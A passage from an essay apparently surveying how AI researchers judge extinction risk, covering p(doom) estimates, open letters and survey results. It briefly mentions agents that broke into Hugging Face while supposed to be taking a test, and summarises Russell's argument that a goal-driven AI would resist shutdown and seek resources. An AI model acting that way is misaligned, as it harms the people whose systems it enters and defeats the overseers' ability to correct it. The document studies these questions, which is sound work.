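He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers would therefore have had nothing to study during the extra months. He compared studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He disagreed with the March 2023 signatories, who thought that unpredictable systems were a reason to stop building larger ones. Amodei thinks researchers learn to predict and control AI by studying models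 capable enough to go wrong in interesting ways. If he is right, a pause is most useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous, but nobody can forecast that date well.

### Personal probabilities and their critics

The September statements introduced p(doom) to a wide audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. The best-known estimates are hard to compare because they refer to different outcomes.

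| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | p(doom) |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | 25% | Catastrophic consequences, including loss of control, severe job disruption and misuse |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | p(doom) |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | About 20% | An AI takeover |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2026) | 10 to 20% | p(doom) |
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
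| Yann LeCun | No figure | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

Hubinger's estimate is one of the most alarming in the table, though it may look like one of the lowest, because it covers only the death of everyone within a decade. Spread evenly over the ten years, it comes to about 1 percent a year. Amodei's estimate is more than twice as high, but The Washington Times (2026) describes it as including severe job disruption, so he could hold it and still think extinction very unlikely.

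Hinton has little faith in such numbers, including his own. Scribner quotes him telling CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) thinks such guesses mislead the public. When the head of alignment science at a leading company says 10 percent, most people assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold also cites another engineer, Bryan Cantrill, who considers it irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear.

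Gold is right that the figure sounds more scientific than it is, but leaving it out has a drawback too. Christiano's "meaningful risk" might be 2 percent or 40, and readers will assume whichever number suits them. Hubinger at least said something definite enough to disagree with, though he could have made it sound less scientific by saying, as Hinton does, that it was a guess.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that there is reason to act even if nobody can estimate the probability well, because the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For example, a 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 100 people has about the same expected death toll as a one in eight billion chance that everyone dies. If Price is right, showing that 10 percent is a guess doesn't help the skeptic much. The skeptic would have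 to show that the true figure is tiny, which is difficult if AI is as hard to predict as both sides say.

One weakness of the principle is that people can imagine more disasters than they can guard against. It helps only if some evidence separates the credible dangers from the merely conceivable ones. For AI, that evidence would have to come from how actual systems behave and from arguments about how more capable ones would behave, since the size of a possible disaster doesn't show that it is credible.

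Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to p(doom) for a different reason. He thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This also makes the published figures hard to interpret, since a researcher who expects strict regulation may give a lower number than one who expects none, even if they agree about how dangerous the technology is.

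### LeCun and the suspicion of a commercial motive

LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, draws the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance about future AI. In 2024 he wrote that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people. He compared people worried about such AI to someone in 1925 demanding to know how to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have answered before the turbojet was invented, and engineers later made jets very safe by refining real aircraft over a long period.

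The remark about the cat is out of date, since AI systems now prove famous theorems, although cats are still more agile. The comparison with aircraft is stronger. Amodei also thinks that safety research needs real systems to work on, so the two men are closer on this point than their public statements suggest. They differ over how bad the early failures could be. A plane crash kills the people on board, but investigators can then find the cause and engineers can improve the next plane. If an early failure of advanced AI is irreversible, as Christiano fears it could be, such improvements would come too late.

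Other critics doubt the sincerity of the warnings, or at least the motives behind them. Fortune notes that some skeptics think AI companies talk of a threat to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects that slowing down is good business, because spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is sensible in a policy that competitors have to accept, but it would also suit a company that is already ahead.

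Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt, and telling the public that your employer is gambling with their lives would be odd marketing. Employees have reasons both to exaggerate the dangers and to play them down. Those who own shares may gain if investors believe that AI will soon be superhuman, and their company may gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But they may lose money if frightened governments restrict the product, and they risk their careers if they embarrass their managers. People who have decided to build a technology also have a strong personal reason to believe its dangers are manageable. It is hard to say which of these reasons influence their statements more overall.

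On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* (2026), they expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and said that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Ben Green (2026) presented the letter as an answer to people who dismiss the danger as hype, because mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves.

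Researchers are good independent witnesses to how fast AI is improving, since it has been solving the problems they work on. But a mathematician who has watched a model prove a theorem has no special evidence about whether AI systems will escape human control.

### An outsider tries to weigh the claims

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, set out in October to judge the warnings for himself. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that another Fields medalist, Jacob Tsimerman, had given up mathematical research that summer to work on AI safety. Tsimerman then asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers was neither an expert nor as worried as Tsimerman, but he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were very high. He calculated that if mathematicians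 could lower the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

Gowers is unusually frank about why he had not looked into the subject before. He had preferred to worry about climate change. He also feared that if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he would have to do something about it or be unable to look his young grandson in the face. Surveys can't easily detect this kind of avoidance. A respondent who has chosen not to think about extinction may give a low probability, and it will count as much as one based on years of study.

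He describes the debate as a series of layers. The bottom layer contains the arguments people think of first, the next contains the standard replies, the next contains the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which never appeared. He mainly argued then that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now puts this argument in the bottom layer, and asks readers who dismiss the danger for such reasons to learn the replies and find answers to them. He doesn't try to persuade them of any particular level of risk, because he is too uncertain himself.

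The layers of replies are a good defense against lazy dismissal, but they don't show who is right. A determined group can keep producing replies for decades, and the people with the most replies are usually those who care most about the subject. Most skeptical researchers have other work and stop after a layer or two. Gowers's change of mind is still informative, because he moved from indifference to serious uncertainty after reading the arguments and had no career in AI to protect or advance.

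### What a list of signatures leaves out

The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* might be a large or a tiny share of those who could have signed. Google and Meta alone had more than 200,000 employees in 2025, so the signatories are well under 1 percent of the companies' total staff. But most of those employees sell advertising, run data centers or do other work far from AI research. If 10,000 people at these companies work directly on advanced models, and all the signatories are among them, about 12 percent signed. The signatories' seniority is better evidence than their number, because a company has few senior posts and only one chief scientist.

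Inferring a researcher's views from a missing signature is also risky. Hinton still worked at Google when the March 2023 letter appeared, and he did not sign it. Amodei opposed a pause that year but called for a slowdown three years later, after his view of the technology had changed. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Gowers explained why he refused to join other mathematicians in a letter about AI in mathematics, and a month later he urged people to take the risk of extinction seriously. Someone at an AI company who shared every fear in *Pacing the Frontier* might still have refused to sign because it asks the US government to support the effort. Others may have worried about their jobs or never seen the text.

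## Surveys that ask AI researchers for probabilities

Surveys can collect probability estimates from AI researchers, most of whom have never signed an open letter. Several teams have run such surveys since 2009, and three of them have used nearly the same question. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist one day, and they assign probabilities totaling 100 percent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

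### Two smaller surveys

When Müller and Bostrom used the question in 2012 and 2013, they invited 549 people and got 170 replies. They invited the most-cited authors, members of the Greek AI association, attendees of the general-intelligence conferences, and participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. On average, respondents gave 52 percent to the two good outcomes and 31 percent to the two bad ones, including 18 percent to existential catastrophe. Seventy-two of the 170 replies came from the general-intelligence conferences, so the averages lean toward that group.

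Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a more systematic survey in 2019. They wrote to 2,652 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent gave 20 percent to an extremely good outcome and 2 percent to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent both times. The dip to 2 percent in 2019 probably doesn't reflect a change in researchers' views. People tend to give round numbers, and when many of them choose among 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, a small change in who answers can move the median from one to the next.

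### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs with outside researchers. It began in 2016 with 352 authors from NeurIPS and ICML. The second round, in the summer of 2022, surveyed 738 authors from the same conferences. For the third, in October 2023, the team added four venues and received 2,778 replies. Authors from the new venues held much the same opinions as the others, and most of the questions stayed the same, so the rounds are fairly easy to compare.

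AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the last of these rounds worked. The team tested the new questions in interviews with computer-science graduate students and others. They put the authors' email addresses in random order and tried the survey on the first 2,006, offering payment to half of them. After comparing the reply rates, they offered payment to everyone, as a gift card, prepaid card or donation to charity.

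The survey assigned most of its content at random, so few respondents can have seen the same questionnaire. About six in ten forecast when HLMI would be feasible. Most of the others forecast the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Each person also gave dates for four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling Lego from instructions. Nearly everyone answered the question about the five outcomes and one of three questions about human extinction. About half then rated a list of worrying scenarios, about half judged an argument about alignment, and about a quarter described what AI systems would be like in 2043.

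Each participant answered only some of the questions, which kept a very long survey manageable but means that far fewer than 2,778 people answered most of them. If 650 people answer a question, chance alone can shift a share near 50 percent by about 4 points in either direction, even in a random sample. In 2022, each of the extinction questions had only about 150 or 160 answers, which doubles that margin to about 8 points.

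Combining forecasts of dates takes more work than combining percentages. Each person gave three points, for example a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 60. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points to estimate that person's probability for any given year, then averaged everyone's curves. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 20, 50 and 80 percent, the pooled chance is 50 percent. The pooled forecast therefore mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreements between people, and readers can't tell from it how much of the spread comes from each.

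### Forecasts of the pace of progress

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Even chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance of full automation of labor by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

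The forecast for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that short interval. The forecasts for narrower tasks barely moved by comparison. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Respondents seem to have revised their idea of where AI was heading much more than their idea of the next few steps. A forecast that can lose 13 years so quickly was never very firm, whatever confidence individual respondents had in it. (The gap of about 70 years between HLMI and the full automation of labor, which sound like nearly the same thing, may be an effect of wording.)

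AI researchers may not realize how much they disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Their individual forecasts varied widely, but when Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their views on its timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44 percent said "not much" and only 10 percent said "a lot".

The team also asked 299 people about I. J. Good's feedback loop. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years, then said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

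| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81 to 100% | 9% |
| 61 to 80% | 20% |
| 41 to 60% | 24% |
| 21 to 40% | 24% |
| 0 to 20% | 23% |

The answers are spread almost evenly, apart from the small group who were nearly convinced. Another group estimated the chance that HLMI would dramatically speed up technological progress, for example by a factor of ten. Their median estimate was 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty. Most researchers in 2023 thus expected a dramatic acceleration at some point but doubted that it would be sudden. Both medians were the same as in 2016, although the expected date of HLMI had moved much closer.

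### The probability of disaster

In the 2023 round, 2,704 people answered the question about the five outcomes. Their answers are below, next to those from the two smaller surveys.

| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Müller and Bostrom, mean | Zhang and colleagues, median | ESPAI 2023, median | ESPAI 2023, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 28% | 27% | 25% | 29% |
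| More or less neutral | 17% | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The figure for catastrophe is 18 percent in the first survey and 2 percent in the second, but one is a mean and the other a median, so the difference doesn't show that fear of catastrophe collapsed. Each column of medians adds up to only 75 percent, because the middle answers for different outcomes usually come from different people. Each median describes the group's answers about one outcome, and the five together are not the forecast of a typical researcher.

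According to Grace and colleagues, 68.3 percent of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Forty-eight percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

Answers to the extinction questions were somewhat higher. These questions covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers include futures in which people survive but have lost all power over their affairs. The median was 5 percent for two of the three versions and 10 percent for the third, which mentioned people's inability to control AI. The means ranged from 14.4 to 19.4 percent. Across these three versions and the five-outcome question, the share of respondents who gave an outcome this bad at least a 10 percent chance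 ranged from 38 to 51 percent.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 percent to 9 percent, and the share who gave it at least 10 percent fell from 48 percent to 38 percent. Public warnings were multiplying in the same period, including the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. The drop mainly reflects less weight on extremes of either kind, not reassurance, since the mean probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly and the median for extremely bad ones stayed at 5 percent.

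### Doubt within a single answer

A mean of 9 percent doesn't show whether researchers are uncertain or merely disagree. The mean would be 9 percent if 100 researchers all put the chance of an AI disaster at 9 percent, but also if 9 of them were certain it would happen and 91 were certain it wouldn't.

Most ESPAI respondents were unsure whether AI would turn out well or badly. Almost two-thirds gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Optimists made up 68.3 percent of respondents, and 48 percent of them gave disaster at least a one-in-twenty chance. The optimists who did so were about 33 percent of all respondents, while 58 percent of all respondents gave disaster at least that high a chance. So more than half of the researchers who saw a substantial risk of catastrophe expected AI to turn out well.

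A yes-or-no question doesn't record how likely respondents think an outcome is. Julian Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent could honestly have given either answer, depending on what they take "plausible" to mean. The result looks like a disagreement between two groups even if most respondents were unsure.

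The spread within ESPAI respondents' answers may overstate their uncertainty. A form with five boxes encourages people to put something in each, and a respondent who thinks extinction is absurd may still write 1 percent out of politeness or scientific habit. This could explain many of the non-zero answers, but it explains answers of 5 or 10 percent less well, since 1 percent is enough to avoid looking dogmatic.

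The last and broadest of the four kinds of unpredictability is uncertainty about what society will be like after advanced AI. Its causes could be ordinary. For example, a researcher might feel able to foresee what AI systems will do but have no idea whether governments will use them well. A wide spread of probabilities also doesn't show which part of this uncertainty worries researchers.

### Surprising and unexplained behavior

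Some questions that Grace and colleagues added in 2023 deal more directly with unpredictable behavior in AI systems. About 650 people judged how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Of these respondents, 82.3 percent thought it likely or very likely that some systems would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals". As noted earlier, 69.1 percent expected some to "frequently behave in ways that are surprising to humans".

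These are large majorities, but the phrase "at least some" is easy to satisfy, since one unusual model from one company would be enough. An unexpected way to achieve a goal can also be welcome, such as a new proof of an old theorem, or unwelcome, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that were supposed to be taking a test.

Researchers in 2023 were fairly confident that AI would surprise people but much less confident that it would seek power. Of the eleven traits, only "take actions to attain power" got a median answer below an even chance. Grace and colleagues point out that this is arguably the most sinister trait on the list and central to a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction. Respondents weren't very sure about any of the traits, and no more than 55 percent chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any one of them.

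In another new question, 912 people judged how likely it was that users of typical AI systems in 2028 would be able to learn "the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". This meant that the AI must correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way that people can understand, whether or not the decision itself is right. Twenty-six percent thought this very unlikely, 35 percent unlikely, 20 percent about as likely as not, 15 percent likely, and 5 percent very likely.

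This is probably the survey's best evidence that researchers expect AI systems to act unpredictably, because it is hard to predict a system's next choice if you can't find out why it made the last one. Still, being able to explain decisions is different from being able to predict them. People predict their friends quite well without knowing how their brains work, and even a perfect explanation of one decision may be useless for predicting what a system will do in a new situation.

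The median answer was an even chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Respondents were less hopeful about 2028, but that question was about typical systems rather than "at least some". Someone who expected no progress between the two dates could still give a higher probability for 2043 if they thought a few systems would always be more honest or easier to understand than the rest.

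### How researchers rate the alignment problem

About 1,300 respondents read a passage by Stuart Russell on why highly capable AI might be dangerous, and then rated the problem it describes. Russell's argument begins with the difficulty of writing down everything people value. Suppose a system manages a large farm, and its only instruction is to grow as much wheat as possible. The owner is fond of the woodland but didn't think to mention it. Every hectare of trees reduces the harvest, so the plan that best follows the instruction has no trees. More generally, a system that optimizes a quantity depending on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. Russell writes, "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." The passage also says that such a system would resist being switched off and would gather resources to help it finish its task.

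In the full results published by AI Impacts, 41 percent of respondents called this a very important problem, and another 13 percent thought it was among the most important in the field. Fourteen percent thought it was unimportant or not a real problem. Fifty-seven percent considered it harder than other problems in AI, and 13 percent considered it easier.

When asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in AI, 31 percent of the same people said more valuable, 30 percent said less, and the rest saw no difference. A researcher could consistently call the problem very important and unusually hard, but no more worth working on than others. They might agree with LeCun that nobody can usefully make an AI safe before knowing roughly how it will be designed, or they might think the problem is too hard to make progress on. The survey did not collect reasons,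 so we don't know how many respondents held either view.

Concern about Russell's problem is also a poor measure of concern about unpredictability, because his argument is largely a prediction. From it, the farm's owner can learn that something left out of the instructions will probably suffer, and even roughly how, but not which of the many omitted things it will be. People who find the argument convincing may worry because the failure seems so foreseeable.

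Support for AI safety research in general was much broader. In 2023, 36 percent of respondents wanted society to give it more priority than it had and 34 percent much more, while 8 percent wanted less. The definition covered any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, such as making models easier to interpret or studying policy. *2022 ai expert survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the growth in support between 2016 and 2022 optimistically, arguing that if AI researchers believe safety research is important, it probably is. Their opinion is some evidence, since they know which problems they can't solve. But few academics object to more research on their own subject, and respondents didn't have to choose between safety research and anything else.

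Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how far concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 44 percent said "to a large extent" and 11 percent "almost entirely". This is in tension with the share of researchers who themselves saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Perhaps respondents thought the public was worried about the wrong things, such as robots becoming conscious and hating their makers. The question didn't specify whose concerns it meant, and some respondents may have had their colleagues in mind.

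### Which scenarios worried researchers most

Respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of the 1,345 people who answered, 86 percent thought that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion came next, at 79 percent. The figure was 73 percent both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using it to control their people, and 71 percent for worsening economic inequality.

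In the scenario closest to the arguments about superintelligence, a powerful AI system has its goals set wrongly and causes a catastrophe. It came seventh when the team ranked the eleven scenarios by how much extreme concern each attracted, just behind bias in AI systems. For every scenario, more than 30 percent of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted, so many researchers took even the low-ranked ones seriously.

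The thirty-year limit may be part of the explanation. The pooled forecast gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, 24 years away, so many respondents doubted that a machine capable of causing such a catastrophe by itself would exist for most of the period, whereas deepfakes already existed. Grace and colleagues also warn that "concern" is ambiguous, because a scenario may deserve it for being likely, disastrous, or both. Someone who thinks deepfakes are certain and extinction is 5 percent likely could call both extremely concerning but feel very differently about them.

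The list had no option for the general worry that nobody knows what AI will do. Respondents who feared this most had to write it in under "other", and only 115 people wrote in anything. This small number is weak evidence against unpredictability as the main worry, since most people who fill in a long questionnaire don't add to it. Most of the leading scenarios describe harms that their authors could foresee well enough to name, and in several the danger comes from people who know exactly what they want AI to do.

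### Surveys since 2023

The ESPAI figures are now three years old and date from before AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. In a 2025 forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk asked whether anything newer existed. Katja Grace replied in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". That October, AI Impacts published answers to questions about its methods, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the long version of the 2023 paper, which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. No results from a later round appear to have come out.

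A different survey made news in November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. It is unclear who paid for the survey, how many people took part, how the organizers chose participants, and exactly what the questions were.

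If the result represents the field, opinion has shifted considerably. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, including only 5 percent who chose "much slower", while 38 percent chose a faster rate and 27 percent chose the current one. The events of 2026 could easily have changed many minds, as they changed Dario Amodei's.

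But the 2023 question was about progress everywhere, and respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The 2026 survey was about frontier development, which only a few companies do. A university researcher could want OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down while hoping that AI for drug discovery speeds up. That researcher might then count as a supporter of slower AI in the 2026 survey and of faster AI in the 2023 one.

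## What researchers say in open questions, rankings and interviews

AI Impacts and earlier survey teams chose a set of outcomes and asked researchers how likely each one was. Respondents with a different worry could do little more than write it in under "other". In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) instead asked thousands of AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

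### The UCL survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) had no ready list of AI researchers, so they made one from a popular site for preprints (papers that authors post without waiting for a journal). They collected 43,325 papers posted in four branches of computer science between January 2020 and February 2024, which had 165,226 authors. They emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors and offered no payment. About 7.6 percent started the questionnaire, and the team analyzed 4,260 completed copies. Some respondents apply AI in other sciences or study its effects on society, so the group is broader than the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed.

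The open question got 3,718 answers. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned every answer to up to three of them. Karanam, the main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories, but that people who know the debate can catch nuances that software would miss.

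No single worry dominated. Malicious use of AI was the most common answer at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and lost jobs (7.1 percent). More researchers named hype about what AI can do as their top worry (5.1 percent) than existential risk (3.4 percent, or about 126 people).

The figure for existential risk is low partly because the category is narrow. The team's example of an answer that fits it is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". The team put answers about keeping AI under human control, or in line with human values, in a separate category, alignment and control (4.0 percent). It also had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). AI Impacts, by contrast, counted permanent disempowerment together with extinction.

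These five categories add up to 12 percent, more than malicious use. The true share is probably lower, because the same answer can appear in several categories (the published shares add up to about 137 percent). But O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Researchers therefore worried most about what people do with AI, whether one combines the categories or keeps them separate.

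### Where worries about the unforeseen would have gone

There was no category for unpredictability. One respondent wrote "Unexpected negative outcomes", and the team put this under general concerns, along with other broad or vague answers. The team could have put answers about a particular kind of unpredictability in any of several categories.

| Category | Share of answers | What respondents there may have been unable to foresee |
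|---|---|---|
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | What society will be like |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | How AI systems will act |
| Performance | 4.0% | When AI systems will make mistakes |
| Black box | 3.8% | Why AI systems act as they do |
| General concerns | 1.7% | Anything |
| Expert understanding | 1.6% | The limits of AI, even for specialists |
| Speed | 1.6% | How fast progress will go |

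The shares in the table add up to 21.9 percent. Even if all these answers were about unpredictability, it would rank slightly behind worries about how people use AI. Most were probably about something else, since the team's example for speed is from a respondent who finds it hard to separate fact from fiction about AI. A realistic count would therefore put unpredictability much further behind.

Some of the worry about how people will use AI may really be worry about unpredictability. Karanam notes that few of the people who feared misuse described a specific one. They may have been unable to guess what others would do with such a flexible tool, or they may have kept their answers short because they thought "misuse" was clear enough.

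O'Donovan and colleagues also asked AI researchers how far AI systems should have to explain their decisions, and compared their answers with those of the British public. On average, the researchers cared less about explanations than the public did. They would probably have cared more if their main fear had been that nobody knows why AI acts as it does.

### A top worry and a serious worry

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. They describe the 3 percent figure as a corrective to the attention given to long-term, speculative risks. Karanam agrees but adds that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

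The survey is good evidence of what comes first to researchers' minds, but poor evidence of how seriously they take extinction, because each person could name only one top worry. If all 3,718 had considered extinction their second-greatest worry, the extinction category would have been empty. A researcher could put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent, the median in AI Impacts' survey, and still write "misinformation" because fake videos are already here.

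In other results, researchers seem calmer than the open letters suggest. Eighty-seven percent of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. But people who expect more good than harm from AI can still see a great deal of possible harm. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 40.9 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

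Researchers' worries also depended on what they expected. Of the UCL respondents, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. The team did not define the term, which usually means AI that can do most things at least as well as people. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, about 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their top worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was the top worry for 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. People who don't expect a superhuman machine have little reason to fear one, so their worries could change quickly if they came to expect it. The survey closed in July 2024, two years before *Pacing the Frontier*.

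O'Donovan and colleagues also believe that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it than people further away. The open answers don't establish this, because they show only that researchers disagree about what is most worrying, and each researcher may be quite sure of their own view.

### The AAAI panel's questions

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 panel report on the future of the field. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. When asked to choose a priority, 77 percent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent preferred pursuing AGI directly.

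The answers about scaling imply that AGI would need new ideas, which might take a long time to arrive. Many respondents probably found this prediction reassuring. It is hard to score because people disagree about what counts as AGI and what counts as a current approach. A respondent who saw Claude help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 could decide that scaling had achieved far more than they expected. They could equally say that companies had changed their methods, which was consistent with their view that new ideas were needed.

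We learn less from the question about priorities, because almost nobody objects to an acceptable level of risk. Respondents who would accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe could have chosen the same answer as those who would accept none.

### Interviews about risk and automated research

Interviewers can ask people to clarify their answers, which is not possible with a questionnaire. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates asked for their views on the future of AI and then presented arguments that advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals and resist correction. About three quarters expected people to build something like AGI eventually, but the interviewees disagreed about whether the arguments were sound. Some were more worried about misuse.

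Five or six months after the interview, about half of the interviewees said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This suggests that many had not thought much about the subject before. It also means that such interviews partly create the opinions they record. Surveys do this too to some extent, although few people change their views because of a multiple-choice form.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) covered a narrower subject, AI systems that do AI research. They invited 182 researchers to interviews, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine came from universities, including three professors and five PhD students, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

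The result mentioned earlier, that 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, is less impressive than it sounds. The team found some participants through their papers on the subject and others through related workshops, and asked all of them directly how it compared with other risks. Interviewing people about a risk they study is likely to turn up a lot of concern about it.

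One reason, given in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make other risks from AI worse. Another, given in 17, was the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand, regulate or control it, which Field and colleagues call "adaptation lag". This is mostly a worry about speed, and it would remain even if everyone knew the speed in advance. But one scientist at an AI company described something like Vinge's opaque wall, calling the moment when AI starts improving itself very quickly "an event horizon" beyond which they couldn't see.

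#### What the participants predicted

Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps researchers write code, then takes over parts of a project, and finally runs whole projects by itself. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

They were less sure about what might slow it down. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. One PhD student pointed out that even human experts with decades of experience find this difficult. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews, and limited data in five.

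At least one participant, a scientist at an AI company, thought progress was regular enough to plan around. The scientist assumed that the length of the tasks AI can complete would keep doubling about every four months, so AI could handle 40-hour tasks after perhaps five more doublings, or 20 months. "You can put it on a calendar," the scientist said. METR has found a doubling time of about three months since 2024, which would shorten the wait to 15 months.

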